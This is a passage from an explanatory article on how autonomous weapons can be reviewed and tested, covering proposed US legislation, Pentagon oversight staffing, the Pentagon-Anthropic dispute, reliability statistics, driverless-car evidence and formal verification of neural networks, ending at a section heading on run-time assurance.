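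One real change is that each approval would expire after three years, and the weapon would then need a new review. Under the directive, an approved weapon can stay in service indefinitely unless it or its use changes substantially. A fixed date would catch gradual changes that nobody had noticed or wanted to report. But the bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved, without defining similarity. If similarity means similar hardware, a retrained drone with the same airframe, camera and explosive would count as approved, even though the software that chooses targets has changed.

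The bill requires less explainability than the directive does. It keeps the requirement that trained operators can readily understand a weapon's design and controls, and it calls for development that promotes "an appropriate understanding of the technology", but it omits the directive's wording about technologies and data that personnel can audit and explain. It would also let the under secretary for research temporarily waive an updated legal review during a conflict, which the directive's waiver does not permit.

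The secretary of defence could waive the bill's requirements for a weapon that no human continuously monitors if a review found it "safer and more reliable for the intended use" than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would have to notify the defence committees in Congress, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

This comes close to treating measured performance as sufficient. If the drone made fewer wrongful attacks than a supervised drone on the same mission, the secretary could exempt it without anyone explaining how its network recognises tanks. The result would depend on the test conditions. The drone might outperform a tired operator watching a grainy video feed over snow, but do far worse over mud. The words "for the intended use" should require the Pentagon to compare the two in the conditions where it plans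 to fight, though the bill does not specify how.

The bill has not become law. But according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee put largely the same language into its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, with the Republican majority's agreement. The committee's version adds a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and requires weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic". Recording the logic is easy for an older weapon that follows a written rule. The drone's log could show the picture and the score, but the logic would lie in the network's settings, and most investigators could not work out the logic from a copy of those settings.

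The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave the details to the department. In the summer, Liang considered the Senate framework's passage uncertain. Congress had still not finished the annual bill by 8 December, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), so the framework was not yet binding.

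### Weapons that change faster than their reviews

A three-year approval looks very long compared with the pace of the war in Ukraine, where forces adapt drones and software in days, as Wood and Hamilton point out. Retraining a network on recent images from the front can make it much more useful. But testing the new version can take longer than the manufacturer needs to build the next one, and a small change in the training data can alter a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to determine.

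Wood and Hamilton think that a review held only at the end of development leaves the buyers far behind the technology. Any defect it uncovers is also expensive to fix, because the manufacturer has already built later versions on top of the faulty one. They propose making review continuous by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, where they would give advice throughout development if the firm wanted it.

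An adviser who had seen a spring campaign might notice in the first month that the drone's training photographs all showed snow. Correcting that then would take a few weeks of new photography, whereas discovering it at the senior review could mean rebuilding the network and repeating most of the trials. The proposal works best for mistakes like this one, which an experienced outsider can spot from the data or the plan.

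Advice helps less with mistakes that only testing can reveal. No adviser can tell by looking at a retrained network that it now confuses tanks with combine harvesters. Wood and Hamilton accept that bureaucratic reform cannot remove the basic difficulty of testing machine-learning systems quickly, and they call their idea "no silver bullet". If the advice is voluntary, a firm that doubts its own product also has a reason to keep advisers away, though it would risk discovering expensive problems late. And advisers who have spent two years helping to design a drone may be too attached to it to judge it well, so the final review would still need outsiders.

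### Who would do the testing

All of these rules depend on the Pentagon having enough skilled people to test the weapons and check the results. The military services run most of the trials. An independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the trials were realistic and rigorous enough. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut by about half, to 46 people. Liang reported that the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries.

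Such cuts reduce the number of people who can tell a programme manager that 300 flights over snow are not enough, even though they do not directly reduce the number of test flights. The loss is hard to see from outside because the programme still produces a test report, which may look just as reassuring.

The Pentagon's AI oversight staff also seem stretched. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, found in an audit that the department's AI oversight office was 70 percent understaffed. Nearly half of the department's plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and its main coordinating council had not met for months. The senior review requires weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's strategy on responsible AI, which is harder to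 check if the department has not fully put that strategy into practice.

Demand for testing is likely to grow. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners aim for a first working capability by 1 October 2027 and want to nominate a commander by 7 January. A new command of this type needs legislation, but the memo says that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command's stated mission is to build cheap unmanned systems rapidly and in large numbers, and the passage Vincent quotes does not mention testing. Producing many cheap drones could help testers, who can afford to crash some in trials, but it also means that one undetected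 fault could be present in thousands of weapons at once.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A public dispute about reliability in 2026 began with a supplier, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It was one of four companies to which the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon asked all four to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on why the company refused the weapons use. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that today's frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

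In response, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued. A district court granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay, which the Congressional Research Service interpreted as undoing the injunction.

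The Pentagon's demand concerned authority more than reliability. Nguyen thinks the fight was about who controls a deployed system and what that system may lawfully do. NSPM-11 later favoured government control. Under it, no company may be able to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Who decides what counts as lawful use remained unsettled.

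The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Any autonomous weapon built around Claude would have had to go through the department's testing, and probably the senior review. The military also knows the missions and the enemy better than a supplier does. But a company that has trained a model and studied its errors knows things about it that a customer would need a long time to discover. The company may also be reluctant to rely on a review that the deputy secretary can waive.

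The dispute was partly hypothetical, since the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Amodei's statement was also very general. It applied to the models of early 2026, which newer ones have since overtaken, and did not specify a weapon, a target or a battlefield. A frontier model might be unable to steer a drone through trees but still be good at telling a tank from a tractor in a clear photograph. To find out whether Amodei was right about a particular weapon, someone would have to define the task and the conditions, run trials and count the failures.

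## What testing can show and how much of it is needed

Testers fly a drone many times, count its failures and use the count to predict how often it will fail in service. The number of flights they need depends on the failure rate they want to rule out. The calculation is simplest when the drone had no failures in testing, as in its 300 runs over snow.

### The arithmetic of a flawless record

Suppose the drone has the same probability *p* of failing on every run, and the result of one run does not affect the next. It completes one run with probability 1 − *p* and *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, the drone would complete ten runs about 90 percent of the time, so ten flawless runs are very weak evidence that its failure rate is below 1 percent. It would complete 299 in a row slightly less than 5 percent of the time.

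Statisticians usually take 5 percent as the cut-off. To claim with 95 percent confidence that *p* is at most some limit *p*₀, testers need so many runs that a drone exactly at the limit would have no more than a 5 percent chance of a flawless record. Setting (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*₀)

For a limit of 1 percent, the formula gives −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so testers need 299 runs. For a limit of 0.1 percent, they need 2,995. The result is close to 3 divided by the limit, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs. The same formula gives the number of runs needed for any figure the Pentagon might attach to its requirement of "sufficient confidence".

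A single failure considerably increases the number of runs needed. The probability that a drone at the limit would fail no more than once in *n* runs is (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ + *n* × *p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ⁻¹. Bringing that down to 5 percent takes 473 runs for a limit of 1 percent and about 4,740 for a limit of 0.1 percent. Testers should also choose the number of runs in advance. A team that planned 299 runs, saw one failure and then flew 174 more has given the drone two chances to pass, so the team's true confidence is below 95 percent. If engineers repair the fault, they have changed the drone, so strictly the testers have to start counting again from zero.

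### What the drone's 300 runs show

The tank drone completed 300 runs without a failure, one more than its testers needed to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that it fails on fewer than one run in 100 in conditions like those of the tests. If it had failed once, they could have claimed only a failure rate below about 1.6 percent.

The 5 percent is the chance that a bad drone would pass the test. The chance that a drone which passed is bad also depends on what share of the drones tested are bad. Suppose that 95 of every 100 designs fail on 1 percent of their runs and the other 5 never fail. About 5 of the bad designs would complete 300 runs without failure by luck, along with the 5 good ones, so roughly half of the designs that passed would be bad, rather than 5 percent.

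Three hundred runs are also too few to show how reliable a good drone is. A drone that fails once in 1,000 runs would complete 300 without a failure 74 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would do so 97 percent of the time. An army that needs the second kind of drone cannot reliably distinguish it from the first with 300 flights.

The evidence from the 300 runs depends on what each run contained. If the ranges had no civilian vehicles, the runs provide no evidence about attacks on buses. Showing that the drone attacks at most one civilian vehicle in 1,000 requires 2,995 encounters with civilian vehicles and no attacks. Two tractors parked on the range would provide 600 encounters over 300 runs, but all with the same two tractors.

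Testers also need to record the type of each failure, since missing a tank and attacking a bus are very different errors. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should brake. They found that a log of failures that omits their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Some errors are also hard to recognise. If the car brakes and there is no crash, someone has to work out whether it would have crashed without braking. Drone testers can avoid this problem on a range, where they know what every vehicle is, but investigators in a war may have only a burnt wreck to examine.

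### Failures too rare to test for

Demonstrating a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs takes a lot of testing but is feasible. Some systems need a far lower limit. Passenger aircraft, for example, are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, this requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

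In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

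Engineers can also repair faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, but each later fault takes longer to find because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program failed on 98 percent of its inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required standard, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

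They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but run quickly in tests. If a system handled one input a day in service and each test took a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. The drone's network partly fits, because testers can feed it stored photographs much faster than a drone could take them. These tests would cover only the network, though, and only scenes that somebody had thought to photograph.

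Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who knew nothing about a system beforehand, and has seen it run for some time without failing, should give it an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. By this reasoning, the drone has about a 50 percent chance of completing another 300 runs over snow without a failure. An observer would need to have watched a system run for a billion hours without failing to give it an even chance of lasting another billion.

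The best-known version of the argument is about cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the same formula with miles in place of runs. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Even in the best case, where driverless cars kill no one during testing, showing with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse would take 275 million miles, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars do sometimes kill people, but 20 percent less often than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing the difference. The study concluded that developers cannot show the cars are safe through test driving alone.

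RAND's mileage requirements are much lower for more frequent events. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches the human rate. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, quotes Strigini as saying that RAND is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety and if neither the car nor its use changes.

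Weapons may not need to meet aviation's standard. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because armies accept some risk of malfunction in exchange for sophisticated protection against the enemy. But a modest requirement per flight becomes severe for a large fleet. An army would need about 300,000 flawless test flights to expect no more than one wrongful attack in 100,000 planned flights.

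### The driverless-car record

When RAND published its study, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo has driven almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but that does not settle the question about deaths. RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the human fatality rate in RAND's study, about three people would have died over the same distance.

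The evidence on more common crashes is strong. Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving a death or serious injury than average human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. They had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. These reductions are far larger than the 20 percent in RAND's example, so they take much less driving to detect.

The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers depends on careful matching. Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that a federal regulator requires, and human crashes from police records in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for crashes with any injury. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by hour.

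The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, did its own analysis. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, and reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. It also reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction as Waymo's. The researchers judged which of 736 crashes, from several companies, a reasonable person would have reported, and kept only 22 percent. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their mileage.

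The advantage has also persisted as mileage has grown. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, Waymo's cars already had 80 percent fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles.

Waymo collected this evidence by carrying passengers, so it could not have used it to decide whether to start. It bases that decision on a separate process of tests and arguments, and uses the crash record as a later check. Developers can limit the risk by starting in a small area and expanding as the record grows, which some researchers call confidence bootstrapping. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports Bishop and colleagues' view that this is inevitable, because any claim of very high safety before deployment has a real chance of being wrong. An army could similarly start by sending the drone over empty snowfields with an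 operator ready to abort. But it would gather useful evidence only while fighting, and the enemy would learn about the drone from the same flights.

### Using evidence from before the tests

RAND's argument leaves out anything known about the cars before they drove. Engineers usually know something, and Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then uses the test results to raise the probability of the rates that fit them best. When tests produce no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one.

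Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the system meets its design goal. Many different priors fit that belief, and the method uses whichever gives the most pessimistic answer. Write θ for the confidence beforehand, ε for the failure rate that the designers aimed at, and *p*₀ for the limit that testers want to claim. After *n* flawless runs, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is within the limit is at least:

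θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ]

In the worst case, good systems are exactly at the design goal and bad ones are just above the limit, where tests are least likely to detect them.

Suppose the drone's designers aimed for one failure in 10,000 runs, and testers want 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100. If the assessor was already 90 percent confident that the design met its goal, 76 runs without a failure are enough. An assessor who was 50 percent confident would need 296, almost the same as the simple formula gives, and one who was 10 percent confident would need 517. For cars, Zhao and colleagues calculated that starting with 90 percent confidence in a design 100 times safer than human drivers would cut RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million. Starting with 10 percent confidence would raise the requirement to 476 million.

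The reduction in testing is justified only if the assessor can defend the 90 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, on the records of similar products, or on simple safety systems that engineers can check by conventional methods. A car, for example, might have a separate device that brings it to a safe stop. No equally simple device distinguishes a tank from a bus, so the drone's assessor would have to rely on weaker grounds. If the confidence comes from engineers who have only seen the drone fly over snow, it fails to account for other conditions, just as the tests do.

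Under this method, flawless runs by the drone also cannot support a claim better than the design goal, however many it completes, unless the assessor has further evidence. Failures greatly increase the amount of testing required. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the cars have one fatal crash during testing. The classical calculation then requires 243 million miles in total, while the conservative method requires 3.9 billion, even with 90 percent confidence beforehand. This is because the conservative method assumes a worst case in which a good car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is bad.

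### Where the assumptions fail in war

These calculations all assume that the test runs resemble future runs. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Suppose one wartime run in ten is over mud, where nobody has tested the drone. The 300 runs put an upper bound of 1 percent on its failure rate over snow, but over mud it might fail every time. Testers can therefore claim only that the failure rate for the whole deployment is below 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 11 percent. More flights over snow would reduce the first term, which is already small, and leave the second unchanged.

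A distribution shift is a change between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. Waymo's driverless cars provide a mild example. Up to June 2026, they had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles, a rate about 50 percent higher. There were roughly 52 crashes in Phoenix and 58 over fewer miles in Los Angeles, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though choosing two cities because they differ exaggerates it. Los Angeles may also be a more dangerous place to drive, since human drivers have more injury crashes there too. Whatever the cause, a forecast for Los Angeles based on the Phoenix rate would have been about a third too low.

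IIHS found a wider spread, with 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin. The Austin increase was probably at least partly chance, because the sample was small and Waymo's longer record shows 84 percent fewer injury crashes there. Moving between these cities is a slight change compared with moving from a test range to a war. None of the cities gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how well the cars drive in it.

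Insurers face the same problem whenever Waymo enters a new city. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) used data on 648 crashes over 116 million miles to estimate how much weight an insurer should give a city's own record when setting a price there. The estimates ranged from only 12 to 46 percent, with the rest of the weight going to the average across cities. Jang also proposed using road layouts, pedestrian numbers and similar data to measure how alike two cities are, but calculated that the benefit would be detectable only with about twelve cities, and an army is unlikely to have good data from that many battlefields.

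Test runs are also seldom independent. Suppose the drone made its 300 runs over ten days, passing the same parked tanks 30 times a day in the same light. If the light and the position of the tanks determined the results, each day was effectively one trial. Ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26 percent on the failure rate. Salako and Zhao (2022) extend the conservative method to such tests in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, where the assessor also states how confident they are that one failure makes another more or less likely.

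Dependence also matters in service. An average failure rate of 1 percent could mean that one drone in every hundred fails, or that all the drones fail together on one mission in a hundred. Drones with the same network are likely to misread the same decoy in the same way, so the second pattern is a serious possibility. It would do much more harm in one place, and an abort button would be of little use to an operator who had to stop a hundred drones at once.

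The assumption that the enemy will not adapt is the hardest to defend. Road users rarely try to make a driverless car crash, but an enemy has every reason to make a drone fail. Suppose a pattern of netting makes the drone fail 80 percent of the time, and one test run in 1,000 includes something like it. The pattern adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the measured failure rate. If the enemy discovers it and puts it on half of its tanks, it adds 40 points to the failure rate in combat. The drone has not changed, but the enemy now chooses which conditions it meets. Ordinary test flights would not warn of this, however many were run, because they measure how often the weakness appears by accident.

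### Simulation, scenarios and deliberate attacks

Simulation allows far more runs than any test range. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 10 billion simulated miles, about 500 times its real mileage at the time. Simulation can also be used to study fatal crashes, which are too rare to study on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more impressive, because a car that obeys the speed limit is already unlikely to cause a crash by speeding.

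Many simulated runs do not by themselves support a strong claim about real ones. The drone's real failure rate can be no higher than its simulated failure rate plus the rate at which the simulator shows a success where a real flight would fail. A million simulated runs could show that the first rate is almost zero. But to show by flying that the second rate is below 1 percent, testers would need 299 real flights without a false success, as many as they needed without a simulator. Simulation reduces the number of real flights needed only if testers have other grounds for trusting the simulator, for example because earlier drones flew as it had predicted.

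*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends that developers justify their confidence both in the behaviour that the simulator models and in the software that runs it. The drone's network, for instance, might recognise computer-drawn tanks more easily than real ones because the drawn edges are unnaturally sharp. The paper also recommends that developers make tests as repeatable as possible and justify any change they make to get a system to run in the simulator.

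Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. Testers can simulate thousands of combinations of light, ground and camouflage overnight, then repeat the few that caused problems in real flights. Scenario testing organises this search by listing the conditions that might matter and covering every combination. Four kinds of ground, three kinds of weather, day and night, and five kinds of camouflage make 120 combinations. Showing separately for each combination that the failure rate is below 1 percent would take 35,880 flights in total, which few programmes could afford.

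Large weaknesses take far fewer tests to find. If the drone fails on 30 percent of its runs over mud, ten flights there have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one failure. Those ten flights would be far more useful than another 300 over snow, but someone has to think of testing over mud, and an explanation of the network could help with that.

Testers can also make rare situations more common in tests and correct for this afterwards, a method known as importance sampling. Suppose a bus appears on one wartime run in 100. If testers put a bus in every run and see 299 runs without a failure, they can put an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate when a bus is present. Failures in runs with a bus would then make up at most 0.01 percent of all wartime runs. Waiting for that many buses to appear by chance would have taken about 30,000 runs. The correction depends on the estimate of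 one in 100, which could be badly wrong on a road full of refugees.

Without such weights, testing every scenario on a list does not produce a failure rate. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for firmer statistical rules in scenario testing on when to stop, how to estimate the remaining risk, and how closely a simulation matches reality. The list also covers only what its writers thought of. If they forgot burnt-out tanks, a drone could pass every scenario and still waste half its explosives on wrecks.

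In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the drone fail. If a plywood tank fools the drone eight times out of ten, the drone has a serious weakness, however well it performs on average in ordinary flights. When the team finds no weakness, the result is harder to interpret, because a real enemy may have more time, more money or a captured drone to experiment on. Testers can record how much effort the team spent before it succeeded or gave up, and bring in new people who don't share the first team's ideas. This gives a rough measure of how hard the drone is to fool, but it doesn't give the probability that a real enemy will fail.

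### Testing again after an update

Retraining can improve the network and still introduce new errors. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the system for a long time without a failure. Jang similarly argues that each release of a car's software changes the risk abruptly, so Waymo's mid-2024 software does not carry the same risk as its mid-2023 software. Waymo nevertheless combines all its releases in one record, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for a clear result on each.

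The conservative method can carry some evidence over from one version to the next. The drone needed only 76 flawless runs because its assessor was already 90 percent confident in the design. If the assessor is certain that a retrained version is no worse, that version needs no new runs. At 99 percent certainty it needs about 20 flawless runs, and at 80 percent about 190, far more than the original. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. They explain that the assessor had strong grounds for confidence in the original design but has only a comparison with it to support the new version. They apply the same calculation to a car that moves to a new city, so the method would also cover an unchanged drone that moves to a new front.

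Testers can save effort by first repeating every scenario in which an earlier version failed. This catches old faults that have returned, but testers can't rely on it to find new ones. If engineers have added those scenarios to the training data, a pass may show only that the network has learned those scenarios, so testers need to keep some hidden from the engineers.

Even the reduced figures are hard to meet at the pace of a modern war. At 30 flights a day, 190 test flights take more than six days. If the manufacturer retrained the drone every week, the army would have less than a day to use each tested version before the next one arrived.

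## What formal proof and run-time monitoring add

Tests only sample the situations a drone could meet, while a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range. A run-time monitor checks the drone in flight and overrides it when it comes too close to a limit. Neither proof nor monitoring requires anyone to explain why the drone's network chooses as it does.

### Proving a property of a network

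To verify a neural network, an engineer first states a property, which is a range of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that range. A program called a verifier then tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, which is an input in the range whose output fails the condition. If the verifier runs out of time, the property stays undecided.

The most common property is local robustness. A network is locally robust at a picture if changing each pixel by at most ε (epsilon, a small number) never changes the classification. Computers usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so an ε of 2/255 means each pixel can become up to two steps lighter or darker. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 brightness values. With five possible settings for each, it has more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ variants, far too many to test one by one.

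Verifiers avoid this by calculating with ranges, or interval bounds. For example, a toy network might take only the brightness *x* of a picture, from 0 to 1, calculate *h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1) and return the score 0.5 − *h*, where a positive score means "tank". An engineer wants to know whether the decision could flip if *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Over that range, 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Taking the maximum with zero removes the negative values, so *h* lies between 0 and 0.2. The score therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.5, which is always positive, so the decision cannot flip.

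In larger networks, the bounds become too loose to show whether the decision can flip. Suppose the toy network also calculates *g* = max(0, 1 − 2*x*) and returns 0.3 − *h* − *g*. Both *h* and *g* lie between 0 and 0.2, so the interval method puts the score between −0.1 and 0.3 and cannot rule out a flip. But *g* is zero whenever *h* is positive, so the score never drops below 0.1. The interval method misses this because it treats *h* and *g* as independent. Such errors add up over many layers.

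Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds by splitting the problem into parts. If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.5, *h* is zero. If *x* is between 0.5 and 0.6, *g* is zero. In both cases the score is at least 0.1, which proves the property. If one half had stayed undecided, the verifier would have split it again. But a network with *n* units like *h* and *g* can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of zero and positive units. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier is practical only if its bounds let it discard most combinations without examining them.

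### From collision avoidance to large image networks

The founding case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its designers had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which an early prototype replaced with 45 small neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points.

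In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a verifier of that name and used it to check ten properties of these networks. They proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, for all 42 networks they checked on this point. They also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table, and engineers planned to correct this by retraining. Checking one property took about 110 hours of computing in total and still left it undecided for four of the 45 networks.

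Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It settled all 18 problems about the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million adjustable settings, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

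The competitors vote on which sets of problems count towards the main track, and results vary widely between sets, so it would be a mistake to expect a 94 percent chance of settling a property of the tank drone's network. For three networks that recognise road signs, the winner settled 36 of 45 problems, all by finding counterexamples. It settled only 123 of 200 problems about two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

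Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the resulting networks aren't always accurate. One such network in the competition classified 84 percent of its test pictures correctly, and 66 percent both correctly and with proven robustness to changes of 2/255. For a similar network trained for changes of 8/255, the figures were only 57 and 35 percent.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another verifier reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. The people who created those problems had removed most cases with known counterexamples and warned that the set might not reveal a verifier that reports false proofs.

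### The specification problem

ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. An engineer can write "the other aircraft is close and directly ahead" as a few inequalities. The drone's inputs are pixels, and nobody can write "is a tank" as a formula over pixels, which is largely why the army needs a neural network.

Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. The proof shows that the network gives the same answer for all pictures very close to that one. It does not show that the network is right about other pictures, since a network that answers "no tank" to everything is also perfectly robust.

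Robustness proofs could therefore miss the drone's dependence on snow. Suppose snow has a brightness of about 230 in the photographs and mud about 80. Replacing snow with mud changes those pixels by about 150 steps, while a proof at 2/255 covers changes of up to two steps. Engineers could prove the network robust at every photograph from the winter ranges, and the drone might still fail on every run over mud. Even shifting the camera slightly can change pixels along the edge of a tank by much more than two steps.

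Some of the competition's problems involve more realistic changes. One set covers movements of an indoor camera, but they can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, one network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the task is to determine whether a second network will always estimate that distance correctly from the drawing. The winner settled 20 of these 21 problems. Engineers could use the same method to draw tanks over mud, but the proof would cover only pictures that the first network can draw. They would still have to show by testing that the drawn mud looks enough like real mud.

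Engineers can also write down the wrong property, even when the inputs are simple. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, and found that it could in 35 of the 36 networks checked. These counterexamples led the engineers to reconsider the rule, and they decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The proofs that succeeded covered only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left for later work the question of whether aircraft that follow it actually avoid each other.

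### Proofs and verifiers written by AI

AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a much simpler program can check every step. Readers then need to trust only the checking program and the statement it checked, not the proof's author. This makes it practical to prove properties that used to take too much expert labour. The drone's manufacturer might prove, for example, that the software between the network and the explosive never permits an attack when the score is too low or after an operator has pressed abort.

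AI can also write verifiers. Two people at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track without a recorded error. That is a very good test record, but it doesn't prove that the program is correct. Ladner and colleagues want the competition eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that others can check, which would make an undetected bug in a verifier much less dangerous.

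Cheaper proofs do not solve the specification problem, since an AI system has no formula for a tank either. Nor can any system prove a false property, and 1,182 of the properties that the winning verifier settled were false. If an AI system writes the specification as well as the proof, people also have to check that the specification is what they wanted. A correct proof of a slightly different property could be worse than none, because it would look just as convincing. (Some researchers try to build proofs from an understanding of a model's internals, which might make them shorter.)

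### Run-time assurance

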